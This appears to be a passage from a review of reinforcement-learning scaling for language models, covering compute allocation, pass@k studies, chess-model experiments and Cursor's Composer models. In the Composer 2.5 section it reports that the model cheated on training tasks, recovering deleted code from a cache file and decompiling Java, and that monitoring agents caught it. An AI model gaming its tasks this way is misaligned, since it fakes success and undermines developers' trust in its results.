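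There is also an attempt to derive such curves from the training algorithm. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, treat the average reward like a weight on a spring that comes to rest at the plateau. Momentum in the updates, which carries part of each change into the next, explains the slow start. Using old rollouts reduces the damping, and training becomes unstable when

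*K* × learning rate × updates between refreshes > 1 − momentum

*K* is the stiffness of the spring, and a refresh is when the latest model starts generating the rollouts. With momentum of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1, so doubling the number of updates between refreshes halves the highest safe learning rate. The theory fitted the training rewards of three models reasonably well, but the team tested this threshold only on a toy problem. The pull towards the plateau also depends on a penalty for drifting from the starting model. ScaleRL has no such penalty, so the theory can't directly explain its ceilings.

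### Dividing a fixed RL budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute still has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × updates

With 32 problems per update, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,000 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 250 updates with 128. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then flattened, while runs with many improved for longer. On easier problems, the best number stopped rising at about 512, although the team tried up to 2,048. On hard problems, it stopped rising at a lower number, because runs with many rollouts per problem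 used much of the budget on problems that the model never solved.

The reason seems to be interference, meaning that an update that helps with one problem can damage the model's performance on others. The model ended up almost never solving some problems that it could initially solve 30–60% of the time. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly. The number of problems in each batch mattered much less, at least on the easier problems.

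Khatri's team found almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem when the total batch stayed the same. Both findings can be right, because Cheng's team tested a much wider range and let the batch grow. Using more rollouts per problem also suits developers with many chips, because they can generate the extra rollouts in parallel.

Larger models use more of the compute budget on each update. Tan and colleagues found that larger models generally learned more from each unit of compute, but this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets, their 32B model beat the 72B one because it could complete more updates.

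The checker can also use part of the compute budget. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared checking with simple rules to checking with a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. With the rules, their 3B model got its best training reward when about 72% of FLOP went to updates. With the second model, which used some of the budget, the best share was only about 44%. When they judged the models on final answers, spending heavily on updates usually worked best with either checker. They generated only two rollouts per problem and tested each model on 500 questions, so these percentages are a poor guide for large runs. The best accuracies with different rewards were also within 2 points of each other, which chance could explain.

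### Why the ceiling may not belong to RL

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers should expect a plateau when the base model and the problems stay fixed. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size fell from 512 to 256, and training with larger groups worsened performance on new problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and found no significant loss from using each problem up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100.

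As a model improves, more of its training problems also become too easy for it to learn much from. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) traces stalled GRPO training to problems the model has already mastered. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a way to reuse these problems by constructing failed attempts at them. In a preliminary experiment, another 443 problems became too easy over 80 updates, but the model's score on the 2025 AIME still rose from 22% to 33%.

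A stronger test is to keep the starting model and add new problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,323 theorems whose proofs software could check. In its self-play method, one copy of the model wrote an easier variant of each unsolved theorem, another tried to prove both, and a third scored the variants for relevance and clarity. The team used the same S-curve as Meta and found a ceiling 7% higher than that of the best ordinary RL method. Ordinary RL never solved 1,346 of the theorems, and self-play proved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts. The 7B model eventually proved more theorems than a 671B model with four attempts at each.

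So at least part of the ordinary RL ceiling came from a lack of useful intermediate problems. But the score counts every training theorem the model has ever proved, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on new ones. Problem quality also mattered. Without the third copy's scores, the problem-writer produced more problems the solver could learn from, but they became long and convoluted, and the ceiling was slightly lower.

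CISPO, which did well in Meta's study, scored lowest of the three RL methods that Bailey and colleagues compared. With CISPO, their model's attempts became nearly identical, and self-play then gave almost no benefit. They suggest that extra measures to keep attempts varied could fix this. A method's ranking on one model and task may not carry over to another.

New problems don't help if the model can't solve even the easier ones. According to *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026), a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may need 10,000 or more rollouts of a problem for a stable update. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) on several worked solutions to each hard problem, and began RL on a problem only once the model solved it at least 5% of the time. On 200 held-out problems in probability and combinatorics, the model scored 14.2%, against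 5.8% for a version that followed the ScaleRL recipe after fine-tuning on one solution per problem. When existing solutions ran out, they had QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model from Alibaba, write more.

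## Chess models: how pretraining sets the return to reinforcement learning

Khatri's team kept the base model fixed in most of its runs, so its curves show little about how pretraining affects the return to RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which Shen, Li and colleagues published in July 2026, measures this effect in small chess-playing models, using 36 runs that combined different amounts of pretraining and RL. Models with better pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games generally improved faster. The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget but stayed below a third. RL raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt much more than the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. That result bears on a dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing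 ones more reliably.

### From human games to puzzles

A language model's pretraining data covers so many subjects that researchers can't easily tell what the model learned before RL. With chess models, they can control all the pretraining data. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and each move takes four: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for events such as check. A program can list every legal move in a position and verify the right one. Models small enough for dozens of training runs can also play reasonably well.

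The team collected 54 billion tokens of fast games between humans on the website Lichess, and removed every game that reached the starting position of one of its puzzles. It pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move.

Supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles, each with one correct line of play, then taught the models to reason entirely in chess moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained 200-million-parameter (200M) model proposed several continuations, and a chess engine chose the best one as the answer. The fine-tuned models therefore learned to write out several possible lines before choosing one.

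For RL, the team used GRPO with 8 rollouts per puzzle. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. Because RL takes a lot of compute, the 36 main runs covered only four model sizes (20M, 50M, 200M and 680M), with about nine amounts of pretraining for each. The team also ran RL on a few 32M and 410M models to check its results.

### The joint law

The team summarised the runs in one formula:

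score after RL = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log<sub>10</sub> *C* − 20)

*L* is the pretraining loss on games the model has not seen, and *C* is the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, *f*(*L*), is the score after 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of RL. The slope *g* is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of pretraining tokens *T*. If *f* is 24% and *g* is 4 percentage points, the formula predicts a score of 20% at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and 16% at 10<sup>18</sup>.

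This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which approximates the middle of the S-curve that Khatri's team used. The chess team fitted it to results on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models had nearly mastered the easy ones.

Pretraining loss predicted the scores after RL very well. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10<sup>20</sup>. The second figure relies on extrapolation, because 5,000 updates of the 20M model would have used less than 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP even if every rollout had reached its length limit. The team therefore extended that model's lines to more than ten times the compute it had used.

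The next table uses the team's fitted curves to estimate the effect of a lower loss. The gains are approximate because the curve for scores before RL fits the data less closely than the other curve.

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

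The slope rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. When the formula was refitted leaving out one model size at a time, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while making the model ten times larger added only 0.4 to 1.4 points. These figures apply to the middle of the S-curve. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and better-trained models had low slopes because they had few failures left to fix.

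Pretraining also seems to raise the ceiling. Only the 20M model had runs long enough to fit a full S-curve. Its estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs with the same algorithm and puzzles but different amounts of pretraining. Lower loss went with a higher ceiling. A low ceiling may therefore be due to weak pretraining, even when the RL recipe is sound.

To test the formula, the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was about 2 points, and it was similar for the four extra runs with 32M and 410M models. When the team left out every run of the 680M model, the error rose to nearly 5 points, compared with less than 2 when it left out any one of the smaller sizes. The formula is therefore least reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to, and these are the models a frontier developer would want to use it for.

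### The best RL share

With a fixed budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for RL. In the 20M model's best measured results at each total budget, the share of compute spent on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. RL achieved little at small budgets because the pretrained model was too weak. As budgets increased, further pretraining brought smaller gains, so RL became the better use of extra compute.

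The team also used its formula to estimate the best split for model sizes and budgets it had not tested. The estimated best RL share rose from about 20% for the 50M model to about 28% for the 680M model, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice. Results change little near the optimum, so a developer could choose a share some distance from it and lose less than half a point. The range of near-optimal shares still rose as the budget grew.

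These shares are for pass@1. For pass@16, extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL, so a developer who can generate many answers and check them should probably put less compute into RL.

They also measure compute in FLOP, and RL takes more chip time per FLOP than pretraining. The team reports that 2,000 updates of the 50M model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Even if every rollout ran to the maximum length, that would imply less than 2% utilization. If RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilization, a 28% share of FLOP would take 54% of the GPU-hours. A developer limited by chip time would then do best with an RL share below 28% of FLOP, because each FLOP of RL would take three times as much chip time as one of pretraining.

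A simpler theoretical model suggests that the best share may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer network that makes six yes-or-no decisions in a row. Supervised fine-tuning gives the network a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. RL gives a reward only if all six decisions are right. A network that is right half the time on each decision earns a reward on only one attempt in 64, so it learns very slowly from RL alone.

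In this model, the best share of compute for RL first rose with the total budget and then fell, probably because longer fine-tuning kept improving the performance that RL eventually reached. The chess team could not have found this effect because it used the same fine-tuning recipe in every run. Patel and colleagues leave out the cost of obtaining worked examples, which may limit fine-tuning more than compute does. Pretraining received the largest share of compute in both studies.

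### Does RL add new abilities?

If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Researchers test this by comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k, where pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%. With 128 attempts, it almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@128 is 96%. If RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 40%, but average pass@128 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

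*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but their starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

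Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score when it has so many attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model gave sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the RL model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though the team checked few problems.

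The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues conclude that existing RL methods neither extend the base model's abilities nor make full use of them. Distillation did increase the number of problems a model could solve, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer RL training would do the same.

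In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues attribute the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RL to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% in the runs that succeeded, though some runs from such early checkpoints failed. When RL started directly from the pretrained model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When it followed fine-tuning on the same questions, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions during fine-tuning, so less was left to discover through RL.

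This explanation can't explain all of the earlier results. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also used models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL, and the base models still outperformed the RL-trained versions when given enough attempts. They tested stronger models and allowed many more than 32 attempts, which may account for the difference.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the gain from RL depended more on the choice of pretraining data than on model size. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths substantially increased the gain on competition problems. A model four times larger, trained on the original data, scored higher but gained no more from RL. This fits the chess result that the slope depends more on pretraining tokens than on parameters.

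Results also vary between tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports lower pass@1024 after RL on most maths tests, but a rise from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

| Study and starting point | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
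| Yue and colleagues, base models | Maths | Higher | Lower, at 128 or more |
| Bansal and colleagues, pretrained 1B model | GSM8K | Higher | Higher, at 32 |
| Bansal and colleagues, same model after fine-tuning | GSM8K | Higher | Slightly lower, at 32 |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 14B base model | AIME 2024 | Higher | Lower, at 1,024 |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 14B base model | BoxNet | Higher | Higher, at 1,024 |
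| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fine-tuned models | Chess | Higher | Mostly flat, at 16 |

Higher pass@k does not prove that a model has learned a new method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* shows mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. The paper also compares one model's approaches before and after RL. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these approaches were new, because a base model that uses an approach 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not using it in 16 attempts.

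### Which moves RL promotes

In chess, researchers can observe changes in rare choices directly, because they can estimate the probability of every legal move. The team did this for a 50M model during its first 750 RL updates, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. It sorted the changes into several categories, three of which matter most here:

- The correct move was already among the model's top three choices and became more likely.
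- The correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely.

The first kind of change dominated on easy puzzles. On harder ones, the second and third became more common. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the correct move the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

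The team also tested whether RL sharpens all the model's preferences by the same amount. They raised the fine-tuned model's move probabilities to the same power, which favours moves that are already likely, using the power that best matched the model after RL. This explained only 17% of the change, so RL affected different positions in quite different ways.

These findings weaken the claim that RL only makes a model's most likely moves more likely, but they don't show that RL creates moves the model could never have found. A move with a probability of 4% counts as nearly absent by the team's definition, yet a model has a more than 99% chance of playing it at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@128 standard the model could already find it.

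The difference becomes much larger when a solution needs several steps. If a puzzle requires three such moves and their probabilities are independent, the chance of solving it is 0.04<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 16,000. Even with 128 attempts, the model would solve it less than 1% of the time. If RL raises the probability of each move to 50%, the model solves the puzzle in one attempt out of eight. RL could thus make a practically unreachable solution common without adding any new steps, though whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

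The improvement was smaller on puzzles with long solutions. During RL, the models searched more alternatives and better moves, but no further ahead. Even after 1,000 updates, when a puzzle required four moves from the 50M model, few of its reasoning traces contained all four.

### From chess to language

The team repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. Each version then received the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL on about 25,000 maths problems. On 500 new problems, versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL. The slope also rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

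This is a useful check, but all 14 versions came from one training run of one model. Loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of token count. It also didn't test the effect of model size, and the team did not estimate the best RL share for language.

That share could be quite different for language models. The chess models were trained and tested on one game, whereas a language model's pretraining has to support many uses that RL barely affects. Loss also fell much faster with data in chess. By the team's fitted formula, doubling the pretraining tokens cuts the part of the loss that more data can reduce by 38%, compared with about 18% in an earlier study of language models. For a developer of language models, RL might therefore become the better use of extra compute at a very different budget.

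The models are also tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, more than 50 times as many as the largest chess model trained with RL. The team also found that it had failed to apply an intended adjustment during fine-tuning for texts longer than those in pretraining. Correcting this improved the fine-tuned models, especially the small ones, so the study may overstate how much model size matters.

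## Grok 4 and Composer: reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

In the chess models, the best share of compute for RL stayed below a third. Some developers of language models have used a larger share. In July 2025 xAI indicated that Grok 4 had taken about as much compute in RL as in pretraining, and Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, later used more compute in RL than in pretraining for its Composer models. Extra RL costs far more at this scale because it is no longer a small addition to the pretraining bill. Cursor still gained 6 to 9 percentage points on coding tests from a twentyfold increase in RL. In October 2025 Ord forecast that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. That forecast is hard to test because, although AI progress stayed fast in 2026, pretraining also sped up, and the public data don't separate the effects of RL and pretraining.

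### The bill when RL matches pretraining

Let *r* be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If a developer uses ten times more RL and leaves pretraining alone, total training compute rises by a factor of

(1 + 10*r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

| RL before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total before, in pretraining runs | Total after | Increase in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 9% |
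| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 82% |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute uses ten times as much additional compute as the last but does not bring a larger gain. At o1's rate of about 16 points per tenfold increase on AIME, a developer starting at 1% of pretraining compute needs another 9% of a pretraining run for the first 16 points and another nine runs for the third 16.

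The table's figures hold only if every FLOP takes the same amount of chip time. If RL runs at a third of pretraining's utilization, the same number of FLOP takes three times as much chip time in RL. Starting from equal FLOP, a further tenfold increase in RL then multiplies total chip time by 7.75 instead of 5.5. A developer short of chips therefore reaches the steep part of the curve sooner.

How far to go also depends on what the same compute would achieve in pretraining. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds *a* points and each tenfold increase in RL adds *b*. If a developer has spent *P* on pretraining and *R* on RL, the next unit of compute adds points in proportion to *a* ÷ *P* in pretraining and *b* ÷ *R* in RL. At the best split these are equal, which gives

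RL's best share of compute = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Ord estimated that it takes six tenfold increases in RL compute to match the gain from two in pretraining compute, so *b* is a third of *a* and RL's best share is 25%. With Jones's exchange rate from Hex, the share is 30%. If newer algorithms have also doubled RL's slope, as Epoch AI thinks possible, it is 46%. These shares are rough because they ignore ceilings and the way better pretraining raises the return to RL. But in all three cases, a developer who pays for both stages should spend less on RL than on pretraining.

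A developer who downloads a free base model, by contrast, pays nothing for the original pretraining, so using ten times more RL raises its total cost nearly tenfold, even when RL is a small share of the model's total compute. It may still use far more compute on RL than went into pretraining, because RL is the main thing it can buy.

### What xAI's chart can tell

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included a chart of training compute in its launch video for Grok 4. Ord describes it as showing pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange, at a level suggesting that the two were about equal. xAI trained the model on 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre. At the time, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

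The chart is good evidence that a leading developer was willing to use this much compute for RL, but much weaker evidence of how much the RL improved the model. It compares amounts of compute, not scores, and a single model can't show how scores change with RL compute. To measure the return, xAI would have had to publish results for the same base model with less RL.

Even the claim that RL used as much compute as pretraining depends on the unit. If the chart compares FLOP, RL probably took well over half of the chip time. If it compares chip time, and RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilization, RL took only a quarter of the total FLOP, within the range that the chess team found best.

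Ord used Grok 4 to illustrate how far RL was from producing another jump the size of a GPT generation. He estimated that xAI would need a million times the total training compute, which he compared to replacing every chip with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. This estimate depends heavily on how much more RL compute such a jump requires. If it requires only 225 times more, the most favourable of the earlier estimates, total training compute would rise 113-fold, starting from equal amounts for RL and pretraining. That is still a huge increase, but developers have managed increases of that size over several years.

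### Composer 1.5: twenty times more RL on one base model

Cursor provides a better test because it changed the amount of RL and kept the base model. Its Composer models are agents that write software inside its editor, reading files, editing them and running commands over many steps. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and used more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain the base model.

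If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. At 5%, the twentyfold increase in RL raised total training compute by 90%, from about 1.05 pretraining runs to 2. Another twentyfold increase in RL would raise the total to 21 pretraining runs.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models on three tests. CursorBench is Cursor's own test. SWE-bench Multilingual asks a model to repair real software in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench asks it to complete tasks on a computer's command line. The discussion of the next model uses the last two columns.

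| Test | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 38.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 40.0% | 47.9% | 47.3% | 61.7% |

Composer 1.5 gained 6.2, 9.0 and 7.9 points. A twentyfold increase is 1.3 tenfold increases, so the return was 5 to 7 points per tenfold increase, less than half of o1's 16 on AIME. Comparing the odds of success allows for different starting scores. Each tenfold increase raised those odds by roughly 20–35% for Composer 1.5 and about doubled them for o1.

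Real software work and contest mathematics are very different, so this doesn't prove that returns fell between o1 and Composer. The figures may also overstate the gains from RL. Composer 1.5 writes out its reasoning before acting, which Cursor calls critical to its intelligence, and it can summarise its work when it runs out of context and continue. Cursor trained both behaviours through RL, but they also let the model use more inference compute. The company has not published scores at equal output length.

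Cursor concludes that developers can keep scaling RL for coding "with predictable intelligence improvements". Its scores are consistent with both that conclusion and Ord's view that the improvements take a lot of compute. But Cursor did not name the base model or give the amount of compute used for pretraining or RL in FLOP. If the base model is small, RL that matches its pretraining compute may use less than a tenth of the compute a frontier developer uses for pretraining.

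### Composer 2: a better base model

For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor switched its base model to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor compared candidates on their programming knowledge, their ability to track a changing state, and how well they predicted Cursor's internal code. It also considered how much they would cost to run.

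Cursor then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code. It did most of this training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Loss on Cursor's internal code fell linearly with the logarithm of compute.

To check whether this would help RL, the company ran a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of further pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and RL run. The copies with lower loss earned more reward after the same number of updates. This agrees with the chess results in a model that people might use, although three copies are too few to show whether better pretraining also raises the slope.

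The jump from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 was 17 points on CursorBench and 14 on Terminal-Bench, much larger than the jump to Composer 1.5. Cursor changed the base, the further pretraining and the RL together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The table also shows that Kimi K2.5, before Cursor trained it further, was within a point of Composer 1.5 on both public tests. Moonshot had presumably done RL of its own on Kimi K2.5, but by switching to a newer open model Cursor got, without any training of its own, roughly what it had achieved by using 20 times more RL on the old one.

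Cursor also found that the model's average score and its best score among several attempts both rose throughout RL. It takes this as evidence that RL taught the model to solve new problems, not just to solve ones it could already solve more reliably. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite, but their base models overtook the RL-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test with few attempts could miss the effect. It may also have helped that Cursor never used the same problem twice, whereas Khatri's team repeated each one about ten times.

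### How far to trust CursorBench

Cursor sells these models and built the test on which they improved most, using tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor argues that public tests are too narrow and that their solutions often leak into training data. Both complaints are reasonable, but Cursor's test is private, so outsiders can't check it.

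Composer also trains with the same tools and setup that CursorBench uses, which puts other companies' models at a disadvantage. The setup affects scores on public tests too. Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's base model, scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's setup but 73.0% in Moonshot's own. Composer 2 beat the higher score by less than a point. It still led Kimi K2.5 by 11 points on Terminal-Bench, so the training did more than fit the model to Cursor's editor.

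### Composer 2.5: harder tasks and a disputed share

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that during RL the model began to solve most of its training problems, after which it learned little from them. Cursor therefore selected and created harder problems as the run went on, and used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests provide a verifiable reward.

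Creating tasks on this scale gave the model new ways to cheat. In one case it recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents.

Cursor also tried to get more information from each rollout. A rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one mistaken step barely affects the final reward. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, for instance, Cursor inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools. It then used self-distillation, training the model without the hint to match the probabilities that the same model produced with the hint.

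Twenty-five times more tasks does not mean 25 times more compute, so we can't use these results to extend the slope from Composer 1.5. The gain on Cursor's own test was also small. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives a CursorBench score of 63.2%, about 2 points above Composer 2's, though Cursor revises the test regularly and the versions may differ. It also reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its coding index with 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65) at their highest settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its faster mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus. These figures confirm, independently of CursorBench, that the model is strong and cheap to run.

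Cursor's own training reportedly made up 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, though the text of Cursor's announcement does not state this. If the figure is right, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot had, but RL's share of the total was below 85% because Cursor's training included further pretraining. If the further pretraining took half of Cursor's compute, for example, RL's share would be a little over 40%.

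Cursor announced alongside Composer 2.5 that it and SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. Huxiu (2026), in *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购*, reported that the model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, reported that the two companies planned to launch their first joint model as soon as 8 July.

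We would expect this from the cost arithmetic if a company had already pushed RL past parity with pretraining. But Cursor had other reasons. SpaceX was buying it for $60 billion in stock, and Huxiu reported that the deal would give Cursor 10 to 20 times more compute. With its own model, Cursor would also no longer depend on Moonshot.

### Ord's forecast, a year later

In October 2025 Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next millionfold increase would raise the total cost about a millionfold. He thought a further tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He also thought that pretraining had stalled, so the industry might have lost its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

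Ord's point about the rising compute needed for RL has held up, since it follows from the arithmetic once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Reports of continued gains from RL are consistent with it. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL recipe that sustains long, log-linear improvement. This is the pattern Ord was worried about, because each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by a constant factor.

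The evidence is weaker for the larger pessimistic claim. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 8 points between October 2025 and March 2026, a pace of about 20 points a year, or 15 if the count starts with GPT-5 in August. The trend for frontier models since reasoning models appeared is 16.6 points a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown. Part of the rise could be the one further jump that Ord allowed for.

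Over half of the rise came by December, with GPT-5.2 Pro. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He credits almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. So OpenAI seems to have made a substantial gain after Ord's forecast with little help from pretraining. It has not disclosed how much extra RL or inference compute the gain took.

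### Pretraining speeds up again

This argument relies on the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, which Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published in November 2026. The losses are given as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%. OpenAI linked the 0.76 model to its first groundbreaking results in mathematics.

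Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about a year at the new one. Ord was therefore right that OpenAI's pretraining had been improving slowly when he wrote, but it sped up within months.

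The change has several possible causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, and released the accumulated research all at once. If so, the new rate may not last. Better data could also be responsible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran small-scale tests of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that improved data had made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improved models. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, the faster fall is weak evidence about the return to pretraining compute, because OpenAI may have used more compute or used it better.

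The measurements are open to doubt. Mowshowitz notes that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made at that point, but it would not explain the drop in 2026.

### Why the return to RL stays hidden

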